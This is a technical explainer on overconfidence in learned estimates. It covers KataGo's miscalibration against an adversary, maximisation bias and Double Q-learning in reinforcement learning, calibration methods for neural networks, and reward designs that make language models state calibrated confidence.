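One objection to the adversarial evidence is that an opponent chose the positions because KataGo fails in them. A program could be well calibrated in almost every game that people play and still lose nearly every game to such an opponent. Suppose that in one self-play game out of 10,000, a ring causes KataGo to estimate a 99% chance of winning when the true chance is 4%. This error adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the average gap between the estimated and true chances for the side KataGo favours. Against an adversary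 that produces a ring in every game, the same error creates a gap of 95 points.

This objection is correct about average calibration, but KataGo's estimates are still far too high in games against the adversary, which are a severe distribution shift from self-play. The win rates count all of these games, including those KataGo won, so the finding doesn't come from looking only at its losses.

Because the adversary selects the positions, these matches can't show whether KataGo overrates its chances more often than it underrates them. The adversary benefits when KataGo overrates its chances and misses a danger, so the adversary's training favours such positions. Training doesn't reward it for finding positions that KataGo wrongly rates as losing. Even a program that made both errors equally often would look only overconfident in these matches. KataGo does make the opposite error, as in the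 puzzle where it was winning but estimated its chances at below 40%.

There is less evidence about typical positions. KataGo's cross-entropy was lower in self-play than in the games it lost to the adversary, which suggests its estimates are much better in familiar positions. However, cross-entropy reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it cannot show whether the self-play estimates are slightly too high or too low. For about three years before the attack, amateurs and professionals had used KataGo, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses. This suggests such positions are rare in ordinary play, but players could easily have overlooked smaller errors. Measuring the typical error would require a reliability diagram from a large sample of ordinary games, with positions chosen before anyone knew the results.

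## Why choosing the highest estimate favours uncertain moves

An adversary beats KataGo by steering it into positions that KataGo overrates. An agent can also reach overrated positions without an adversary, by always playing the move with the highest estimate. Every estimate contains some error, and a move is more likely to have the highest estimate if its error is positive. The chosen move's estimate is therefore too high on average, even if the errors cancel out over all the moves considered. This upward error is called *maximisation bias*, and it favours the moves the agent knows least about.

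### Picking the best of ten equal moves

Let *q*<sub>i</sub> be the true value of move *i*, and let the agent's estimate be *Q*<sub>i</sub> = *q*<sub>i</sub> + *e*<sub>i</sub>, where each error *e*<sub>i</sub> averages zero. Call the truly best move *b*. The highest estimate can never be lower than the estimate for *b*, so on average

mean of max *Q*<sub>i</sub> ≥ mean of *Q*<sub>b</sub> = *q*<sub>b</sub> = max *q*<sub>i</sub>

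On average, the highest estimate equals the best move's true value only if that move always gets the highest estimate. If an error can ever lift another move above the best one, the highest estimate is too high on average.

Suppose an agent has ten moves, each with a true winning chance of 50%, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the best-looking move has an average estimate of

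50% + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 57.7%

With two moves the figure would be 52.8%, and with 100 moves it would be 62.5%. All the moves are equally good, so the agent loses nothing by its choice, but it is overconfident by 7.7 points about the move it plays.

### One familiar move against nine unfamiliar ones

The bias becomes costly when the agent understands some moves better than others. Suppose it knows that one move wins exactly 52% of the time. Nine other moves win 48% of the time, but the agent judges them with independent errors of 8 points. The largest of nine errors averages 1.485 standard deviations, so the best-looking of the nine has an average estimate of

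48% + 1.485 × 8 ≈ 60%

The agent plays the familiar move only if all nine estimates fall below 52%, which happens about 4% of the time. In the other 96% of cases, it gives up 4 points of winning chance while estimating a gain of about 8.

The agent errs because any of the nine uncertain estimates can be much too high, while the estimate for the familiar move cannot. This happens even though the agent has no preference for risk and its estimates for the nine moves are right on average. If its estimate for the familiar move had the same 8-point errors, the agent would choose that move about 20% of the time. If there were instead only one unfamiliar alternative, the agent would choose wrongly 31% of the time. The same would be true if the nine moves all shared a single error, for example because they all depended on the same misjudged group of stones.

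### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. That option tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when the analysts are unbiased.

The disappointment depends on how far apart the options' true values are. In a simulation with three options and errors of one unit, it averaged 0.85 units when the true values were equal. When they were one unit apart, it averaged 0.54 and the analyst chose correctly 73% of the time. At three units apart, it averaged 0.07 and the choice was correct 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), a correction to the original paper, which reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

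Smith and Winkler proposed using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In a simple version, the agent pulls each estimate towards what is typical for moves of that kind, and pulls harder when the estimate is less reliable:

adjusted estimate = typical value + *w* × (estimate − typical value)

*w* = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Suppose an agent has learned that unfamiliar moves are worth 48% on average and that their true values vary by about 4 points. With 8-point errors, *w* is 16 / (16 + 64) = 0.2. An estimate of 60% then becomes 48 + 0.2 × 12 = 50.4%, so the agent plays the familiar move worth 52%.

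This adjustment is a form of calibration. In the first example, the errors average zero, but the estimates are badly calibrated, because a move rated at 57% wins only 50% of the time. If each estimate were calibrated given everything the agent knew about the position, including its other estimates, choosing the highest would create no bias. To make the adjustment, however, the agent has to know how large its errors are.

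### How Q-learning spreads the error

In a single decision, an inflated estimate affects only one choice. *Q-learning*, a method for training agents by reward, can spread it to many others. The agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it receives a reward *r*, reaches a new situation *s*′, and moves its estimate towards a target:

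target = *r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

The *discount factor* *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The target uses the agent's highest estimate for the next situation, so it includes the maximisation bias. The agent then learns an inflated value for the earlier action, which can inflate the target for the action before that.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the effect for *n* equally good actions with errors spread evenly between −*ε* and +*ε*. The average target is too high by *γc*, where

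*c* = *ε*(*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, *c* is about 0.067. Suppose reaching a goal earns a reward of 1 and *γ* is 0.95. The action that reaches the goal is worth 1, so the action before it should be worth 0.95, but the bias raises its learned value to 0.95 × 1.067 ≈ 1.01. Being two steps from the goal then looks better than being one step away, and an agent that follows these values may never arrive. Thrun and Schwartz showed that, if the bias is at its maximum at every step, learning should fail in this way when *γ* is above 1 / (1 + *c*), which is 0.9375 here.

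A simulated robot was also trained to reach a goal past an obstacle. One version learned well with moderate discount factors but failed completely at 0.98. In another version, the learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more, although no correct value could be above 1.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) gives a simpler demonstration with roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or walk away with $0, which is the best choice. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A better schedule for the size of the updates reduced this to about $9.60, still far too high. The errors were almost identical for all the bets, but the bias did not raise the estimate for walking away, because its value was certain, so an agent following these estimates would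 keep gambling.

### Double estimation, step by step

Van Hasselt's remedy is to choose an action with one set of estimates and value it with another. *Double Q-learning* keeps two tables of estimates, A and B, and handles each new experience as follows:

1. It picks one table at random to update, say A.
2. It finds the action that has the highest estimate in A for the new situation.
3. It looks up the value of that same action in B.
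4. It moves A's estimate for the previous action towards the reward plus *γ* times B's value.

When the agent picks table B to update, the two tables swap roles. Each experience updates only one table, so a lucky run that makes an action look good in A does not affect its value in B. The agent can choose actions using the average of both tables, so it still uses all of its data.

With the ten equal moves, the highest estimate in A averages 57.7%, but the same move's estimate in B averages 50%, which is correct. With the familiar and unfamiliar moves, the move with the highest estimate in A is still an unfamiliar one 96% of the time, and its estimate in B then averages 48%. The double estimate of the position therefore averages about 48.1%, which is accurate for the move selected using A but almost 4 points below the value of the best move. Van Hasselt proved that this underestimation occurs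 in general. On average, the double estimate equals the mean of the actions' true values, weighted by how often each action has the highest estimate in A. That mean cannot exceed the highest true value, and it is lower whenever a worse action sometimes has the highest estimate in A.

Double estimation keeps the inflated 60% from affecting earlier decisions, though it does not by itself make the agent choose the familiar move. Suppose the agent can enter this position or another one worth 55%. An agent using ordinary Q-learning values this position at about 60% and enters it, while one using double estimation values it at 48% and correctly chooses the other.

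In roulette, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning and did not underestimate them significantly. Van Hasselt also tested both methods on a small grid, where each step before the goal earned −12 or +10 at random. Double Q-learning earned much more reward, yet after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting square was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's. The size of an agent's error can therefore be a poor guide to how well it chooses.

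### The Atari experiments

Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be close to zero in games, because a position often has only a few good moves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver tested this on 49 Atari video games. They studied deep Q-network (DQN), a program that uses Q-learning and a neural network to learn each game from the screen image.

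"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" shows that the bias can arise without random rewards or independent errors. If *m* actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates sum to zero with a mean square of *C*, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(*C* / (*m* − 1)). For ten such moves with a root-mean-square error of 5 points, the highest estimate is at least about 1.7 points too high, whatever caused the errors.

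DQN already had an *online network*, which learns, and a *target network*, a copy of the online network that the program refreshes at intervals. DQN uses the target network both to select the next action and to estimate its value. The modified program, Double DQN, selects the action with the online network and estimates its value with the target network. Van Hasselt and colleagues left everything else unchanged, including settings that DQN's developers had tuned for the original program.

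"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" measures overestimation by comparing each program's average value estimate with the discounted reward its best learned policy actually earned. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. The error was slight in Pong, which DQN played optimally anyway, but so large in Asterix and Wizard of Wor that the paper plots it on a logarithmic scale. In those two games, DQN's scores fell as its estimates rose. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to its real rewards, and its training was more stable.

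In the scores below, 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's performance. The second test started from positions in a human expert's games, so that a program could not succeed by memorising one sequence of actions.

| Test | Measure | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual start, 5 minutes | Median | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| Usual start, 5 minutes | Mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | – |
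| Human positions, 30 minutes | Median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Human positions, 30 minutes | Mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

In the five-minute test, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games, lower in 18 and the same in one. In Road Runner, Double DQN scored 617% to DQN's 233%, but in Centipede it scored 21% to DQN's 63%. The two programs differed only in their training target, so the average gain is good evidence that overestimation was hurting DQN, although the 18 lower scores show that reducing it does not help in every game.

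### Whether the bias persists

In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated action values in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, in which their agents earned no reward. They attribute the remaining error to the target network. Because it is an older copy of the online network, the two share many mistakes and are likely to overrate the same actions.

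Nagarajan and colleagues' program trains two sets of estimates that share most of one network. Each set supplies values for the other, as in the original Double Q-learning. The program overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games, scored higher in 47, and did 31% better on a combined measure of scores. But reducing overestimation further did not always help. When they gave each set its own network, the program often underestimated, and the gain over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Splitting the stored experience between the two separate networks lowered the estimates further and made play substantially worse in the 11 games they tested.

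*Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) also reports that DQN overestimates action values in every game tested, and that a new variant reduces the error in all of them. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) identifies a feedback loop caused by the neural network. Successive situations in a game look alike, so raising the estimate for an action in one situation also raises it for the same action in the next. That action is then more likely to have the highest estimate there, which raises the target again.

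Overestimation may be worse for teams of agents, because each added member multiplies the number of joint actions. *QSIM* (2026) gives an upper bound on this bias that grows with the square root of the number of agents, so a team four times as large has twice the bound. The actual bias may be much smaller.

Developers of such agents still rely on corrections. For example, *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) describes a program that predicts a range of possible values and discards the largest ones when it computes a target. The program performed substantially worse without this step. All of this evidence concerns agents that learn from their own value estimates, so it does not show how large the bias is in Go programs such as KataGo, which learn to evaluate positions from the results of finished games.

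### Learning from a fixed record of play

An agent that keeps playing can correct its mistakes. If it overrates a move, it will play the move, do worse than expected and lower its estimate. In *offline* learning, the agent learns only from a fixed record of past games, so it can't test its estimates by playing.

Suppose players in the recorded games always chose the familiar move worth 52%. The agent's network still produces estimates for the nine moves that nobody tried, and the highest of these is about 60% on average. Q-learning uses this highest estimate in its targets for earlier positions. No recorded game shows what happens after the untried move, so further training on the same games will not correct the estimate.

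The agent's training error may not reveal the problem either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) demonstrates this with a model of when to replace an engine. The engine has low or high mileage, and its owner can keep or replace it, which makes four combinations of mileage and action. The survey leaves one combination out of the data and sets its estimate ten units too high. The estimates for the other three can then fit the data with zero training error, even though each is wrong by between 7.36 and 9 units.

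Pessimistic methods lower the estimates for actions that the agent has little evidence about. Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested predicting low values wherever data are sparse, for example by adding artificial training examples with low targets. Another approach is to subtract a penalty proportional to the uncertainty:

cautious estimate = estimate − *k* × size of typical error

With *k* = 2, the agent subtracts 16 points from its estimate for each of the nine unfamiliar moves, and so chooses one of them about 5% of the time instead of 96%.

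The penalty can also make the agent reject good moves. If there were a single unfamiliar move and it was really worth 65%, the agent would choose it 95% of the time without the penalty but only 35% of the time with it. The method also needs a reasonable measure of the agent's uncertainty. Disagreement between several networks is one possible measure, but it fails when the networks make the same mistake.

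Clipped double Q-learning also uses two networks, but both learn from the lower of their two values for the next action. With independent errors of 8 points, the lower of two estimates is on average 4.5 points too low, and larger errors lower it further. Nagarajan and colleagues note that this method differs considerably from Double Q-learning because both networks train on the same experiences and towards the same target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites research from 2019 that found the method could set values too low when uncertainty is high.

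### Useful optimism

An agent that is still learning has a good reason to try moves it is unsure about. Suppose it plays each of the nine unfamiliar moves in 100 games, instead of a familiar move that wins 52% of the time. If the unfamiliar moves all win 48% of the time, the agent wins about 36 fewer games out of the 900. If one of them instead wins 60% of the time, the agent wins only about 24 fewer. Playing that move from then on raises its chance of winning by 8 percentage points, so it makes up the lost wins after about 300 more games.

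Researchers use the term *optimism in the face of uncertainty* for giving untried actions a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries them, as AlphaGo's search does with rarely visited moves. Van Hasselt distinguishes this from the maximisation bias, which can remain after the agent has tried an action many times. In roulette, an initial estimate of $0 for every bet is already optimistic, because every bet loses money on average, whereas Q-learning reached its $22 estimate after 100,000 rounds.

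An agent that overrates an action tends to try it more often, which van Hasselt notes can reduce the error. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that a controlled amount of overestimation can help in some environments. The benefit depends on the agent being able to learn from the result. In a tournament game or with a fixed record, the agent bears the consequences of trying the action but cannot use what it might have learned.

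### When the bias harms play

As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, raising every estimate by the same amount leaves the agent's choices unchanged. *ADDQ* (2025) likewise argues that agents should avoid overestimation that differs between nearby options. In the roulette example, the errors for the 170 bets were within a few cents of one another, but one alternative with an exact value was enough to make the agent choose wrongly.

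The harm also depends on the size of the errors relative to the real differences between options. In the engine model, the better action at high mileage is worth 0.231 more than the other. With independent errors of 0.05, the maximisation bias is 0.00001 and the agent almost always chooses correctly. With errors of 0.5, the bias is 0.18 and the agent chooses the worse action about 37% of the time. The agent is therefore fairly safe when one move clearly wins, but errors affect its choice more when many moves are of similar value.

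Go programs have some protection because they search before they move. The best-looking move receives the most visits, so if its first evaluation was too high by chance, later evaluations usually bring the average down. Search helps much less when the evaluations share an error, such as KataGo's misjudgment of rings.

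## How training makes models overconfident, and how it can correct them

Choosing the highest estimate makes an agent overconfident even when the errors in its estimates average zero. Training can also inflate the estimates. A network can become too certain by fitting its training examples too closely, stay certain about inputs unlike those examples, and learn from rewards that don't favor expressing doubt. Each problem has remedies, but they work best on cases that resemble the ones used to develop them.

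### Fitting the training examples too closely

A network that classifies images or predicts winners usually learns by minimising its *log loss*, also called cross-entropy, which Wang and colleagues used to score KataGo's estimates. The loss is 0.22 when the network gives the correct answer a probability of 80%, and 0.01 when it gives 99%. A network that already gets nearly every training example right can therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain about all of them.

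That certainty increases the loss on new cases. Suppose a network chooses between two answers and is right on 80% of examples it has not seen. If it always assigns its choice a probability of 80%, its average loss on those examples is 0.50. If it always assigns 99%, the average rises to 0.93, because the loss on each mistake is now 4.6. But its loss on the training examples, which it gets right, falls from 0.22 to 0.01, so training favours the 99%.

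In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found this pattern in the image classifiers of the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a 5-layer network of an older design. In a variant of the 110-layer network, the log loss on test images rose late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The network became less well calibrated as it became more accurate, so developers who watched only its accuracy would have missed the problem.

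Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, and so did networks with less *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. Calibration kept improving as Guo and colleagues strengthened this penalty well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim to have shown that any of these factors caused the overconfidence.

### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* corrects the probabilities after training, without changing the network. If *z*<sub>k</sub> is the network's raw score for answer *k*, the corrected probability is

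*p*<sub>k</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*)

The temperature *T* is 1 during training, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The experimenter picks the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on cases held out of training. With two possible answers, a probability of 99% means the raw scores differ by 4.6. Dividing the scores by a *T* of 2 lowers the probability to 91%, and dividing them by 3.3 lowers it to 80%, the right figure for the network in the example.

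This single number reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A correction with thousands of adjustable numbers overfitted the small held-out set, which raised the ECE to 25.5%.

Temperature scaling never changes which answer has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. It also preserves the order of a Go program's estimates of its chance of winning, so it affects play only where the size of an estimate matters, such as when the program resigns below 20% or averages the estimates of many positions in a tree search.

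Temperature scaling also cannot correct every kind of overconfidence. In a two-player game it moves every estimate towards 50%, which helps a program that overrates whichever side is ahead. But an agent that estimates 60% when its true chance is 45% needs its estimate lowered past 50%. *Platt scaling*, the older method that Guo and colleagues simplified, can do this because it adds a constant to the raw score.

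Overconfidence did not keep growing as networks improved. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the newest image classifiers, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Size and amount of training did not fully explain this, so they concluded that a network's design strongly affects its calibration. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that studies still disagree about how well calibrated recent networks are. The 2017 result is therefore best read as describing one generation of networks and a mechanism that can recur.

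### Confidence far from the training data

Some networks become more certain as inputs move further from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a common type of classifier in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The classifier's basic unit, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its raw scores are linear functions of the input.

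A straight line leading away from the training data eventually enters a last region and never leaves it. There, the difference between the two highest scores usually grows in proportion to the distance. The exception is a direction in which both scores grow at the same rate. If the difference equals half the distance and there are only two possible answers, the network's confidence is 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20, even though it has no training examples nearby.

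Temperature scaling does not solve this. With *T* = 3, the network reaches 99.3% confidence at a distance of 30 instead of 10. Hein and colleagues instead changed the training to penalise high confidence on inputs far from the data. As in adversarial training, they searched around each such input for the point where the network was most confident. This greatly reduced confidence far from the data, and the error rate on the original task stayed about the same.

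The proof relies on inputs that can move arbitrarily far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that images cannot, because pixels have a minimum and a maximum value. Go positions cannot either, since every intersection is empty, black or white. The proof therefore does not explain KataGo's near-certainty about rings, although that is an example of misplaced confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

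### Why corrections do not carry over

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out cases used to choose *T* come from the same distribution as the cases the network handles later. Suppose the network in the example is right 80% of the time on familiar cases but only 55% of the time on unfamiliar ones, and assigns its choice a probability of 99% in both. The temperature of 3.3 lowers 99% to 80% in both, which is correct for the familiar cases but still 25 points too high for the unfamiliar ones.

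More elaborate corrections for language models have the same problem. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a second language model to predict whether the first one's answers were correct. Its ECE was 0.07 on the kind of question it was trained on and averaged 0.24 on six other question sets. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, tested a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. Its ECE was 0.02 on the trivia questions it was trained on, but 0.21 on medical exam questions and 0.48 on common-sense questions. The model's own uncorrected confidence was better on the common-sense questions, with an ECE of 0.28.

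### What ensembles add

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points and average their estimates. If five networks all give a familiar position a 98% chance of winning, their average is also 98%. In an unfamiliar position they may generalise differently and give 99%, 98%, 97%, 10% and 6%, for an average of 62%. Each network gives a confident estimate, but their disagreement shows that the training data did not determine the answer.

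Agreement among a language model's repeated answers can also be used to estimate confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared this agreement with the confidence stated by Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on trivia questions. Agreement was better calibrated (an ECE of 0.11, against 0.35 for stated confidence) and better at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.59). This required no training, but the model had to answer every question several times.

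An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its networks share. Many versions of KataGo, for example, misjudge rings. Damani and colleagues found the same limit when they had one model assess the same answer repeatedly and averaged its confidence. Calibration improved only modestly, because the repeated assessments were nearly the same for most questions.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Many language models are trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring teaches models to guess. An answer with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has the higher expected score.

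Their proposal is to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error and to state the threshold *t* in the instructions. Answering then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. With *t* = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 70% it would lose 0.2 points, so it should decline. With *t* = 0.5 an error costs one point, which is the bet that Barkan and colleagues offered in their programming contracts.

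The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The cautious model declines those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 8 right and 32 wrong, and scores 68 under right-or-wrong grading. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the guessing model scores 68 − 96 = −28, while the cautious model still scores 60.

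Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an answer that admits ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with errors. They argue that adding a few special tests for invented answers will not help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

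This argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model that accurately estimates a 20% chance that its guess is right, and guesses anyway, is responding correctly to its reward, like a Go program that gambles in a lost position. A right-or-wrong reward also doesn't depend on any probability the model states, so it gives the model no incentive to exaggerate that probability or to state it accurately.

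Even so, stated confidence can rise under such a reward. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on HotpotQA questions with a right-or-wrong reward. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and its ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The original model's figures imply an average confidence of about 93%. After training, the ECE and the Brier score were both 0.37 and the AUROC was 0.50, which match the scores of a model that claims 100% confidence every time and is wrong 37% of the time. Calibration improved only because accuracy rose more than confidence did. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

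### Tuning on human preferences

Developers also train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer a confident tone, or reward models score it higher, this training can directly reward overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that such training rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, but does not measure the effect.

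The best-known measurement dates from 2023, when OpenAI compared GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The model was well calibrated before and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues attribute the initial good calibration to the log loss used in *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. If a group of the model's probabilities were too high or too low on average, shifting them all would reduce the loss, so they must be right on average when the loss is at a minimum. Later training for reward removes this pressure toward calibration.

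The same log loss made the image classifiers of 2017 overconfident, probably because they had learned nearly all their training examples, so being certain about those examples did not raise their loss. Throughout pretraining, a language model gets text that it predicts badly, so too much certainty raises its loss.

More direct evidence comes from a 2024 study by Leng and colleagues, which Bani-Harouni and colleagues summarise. It found that standard reward models give higher scores to answers that come with high stated confidence. Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, but neither did well when Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested them on trivia questions. The corrected models had ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.35 for uncorrected Llama-3-8B, and answered fewer questions correctly.

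However, Damani and colleagues cite work from 2023 which found that, after preference tuning, the confidence models state in words is better calibrated than the probabilities they assign to their answers. The decline in GPT-4's calibration was in those probabilities. Preference tuning has also reduced some errors, such as repeating common misconceptions. The evidence that it can worsen calibration is reasonably good, but it comes from older models and does not show how large the effect is in the leading models of 2026.

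### A reward that favours the true probability

A reward can take the stated probability into account. Damani and colleagues have the model give an answer and a confidence *q*, and then reward it with

*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards correctness, and the second is the squared error that the Brier score averages. If the answer's true chance of being correct is *p*, the average reward is

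*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model controls *q*, and the last term is smallest when *q* = *p*. If the true chance is 60%, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, stating 100% scores 0.20, and stating 0% scores 0. A model that sets *q* = *p* scores *p*² on average, which grows with *p*, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

The reward needs the correctness term because, with squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that adding correctness removes this loophole for the squared error but not for every proper score. With a logarithmic score, a model that has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence would get 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the zero it could get by giving a deliberately wrong answer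 with 0% confidence.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues do use a logarithmic reward, log *q* for a correct answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. Stating the true probability again earns the highest average reward, and a confident error is penalized far more heavily than under the squared error. To keep the model from improving its reward by answering badly, they have it answer first and then train only the confidence that follows.

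### Results and transfer to new questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, so that the appropriate level of confidence varied between questions. They tested the model on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

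| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

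The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It also helped on new questions, but the ECE there was still large, at 0.21. On some of the new question sets, the model's confidence in different answers to the same question added up to more than 100%, even though only one of them could be correct.

The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but most of the improvement came from the change in reward. Without the analysis, the model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward lowered that model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

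Training on mathematics problems gave a less favourable result. The calibration reward reduced ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other subjects it reduced ECE from 0.49 to 0.25, but also reduced accuracy from 52.5% to 50.9%. Another version of the model, first trained on 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty, had the best calibration on other subjects, with an ECE of 0.18, but its accuracy there fell to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the preliminary training made the model lose some of its existing knowledge.

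As intended, the logarithmic reward did not reduce accuracy. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used it to train Llama-3-8B to state its confidence in its answers to trivia questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Before training, the model mostly stated 8 or higher. Training lowered its ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

Transfer was uneven here too. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On common-sense questions it was 0.29, about the same as before training, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, but it matched the model's overall accuracy no better than before. That accuracy depends on how hard the questions are, and training on one set doesn't directly teach a model how hard another set is.

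### Training agents to predict the outcome of a task

An agent working through a long task needs to know whether the whole attempt will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) directly trained an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B to predict this. The agent attempted each task six times and stated at every step its confidence, *q*, that the attempt would succeed. The attempt's result, *y*, became the label for all its steps, and each step earned a reward of 1 − (*q* − *y*)² for its confidence, along with a reward for success.

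Hathidara tested four versions of this reward in ALFWorld, the household simulation. Each included a small extra term to keep the agent's confidence from collapsing to a single value or to the ends of the scale. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed 19% to 20% of its tasks, about as many as before. A control version rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format had an ECE of 0.43, so the improvement came from the calibration reward.

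Much of that improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails, as Hathidara acknowledges. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% before training to between 8% and 16% afterwards, which is still too high. A forecast that always gave 5.7% would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. Their advantage was somewhat clearer in the first three steps, where they scored between 0.137 and 0.157, compared with 0.161 for a constant forecast.

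The agents did learn to discriminate better over those first three steps, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara then separated two skills that this figure combines, recognising which tasks are hard and recognising which attempts at the same task are going badly. The gain came from recognising hard tasks. AUROC within a task did not reliably improve, so the experiment failed the main test Hathidara had set in advance.

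The reward may explain this. If all six attempts at a task fail, the lowest stated confidence gets the highest reward at every step. The agent therefore learns to state low confidence on that task from the start, without learning what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. It can learn that only from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail.

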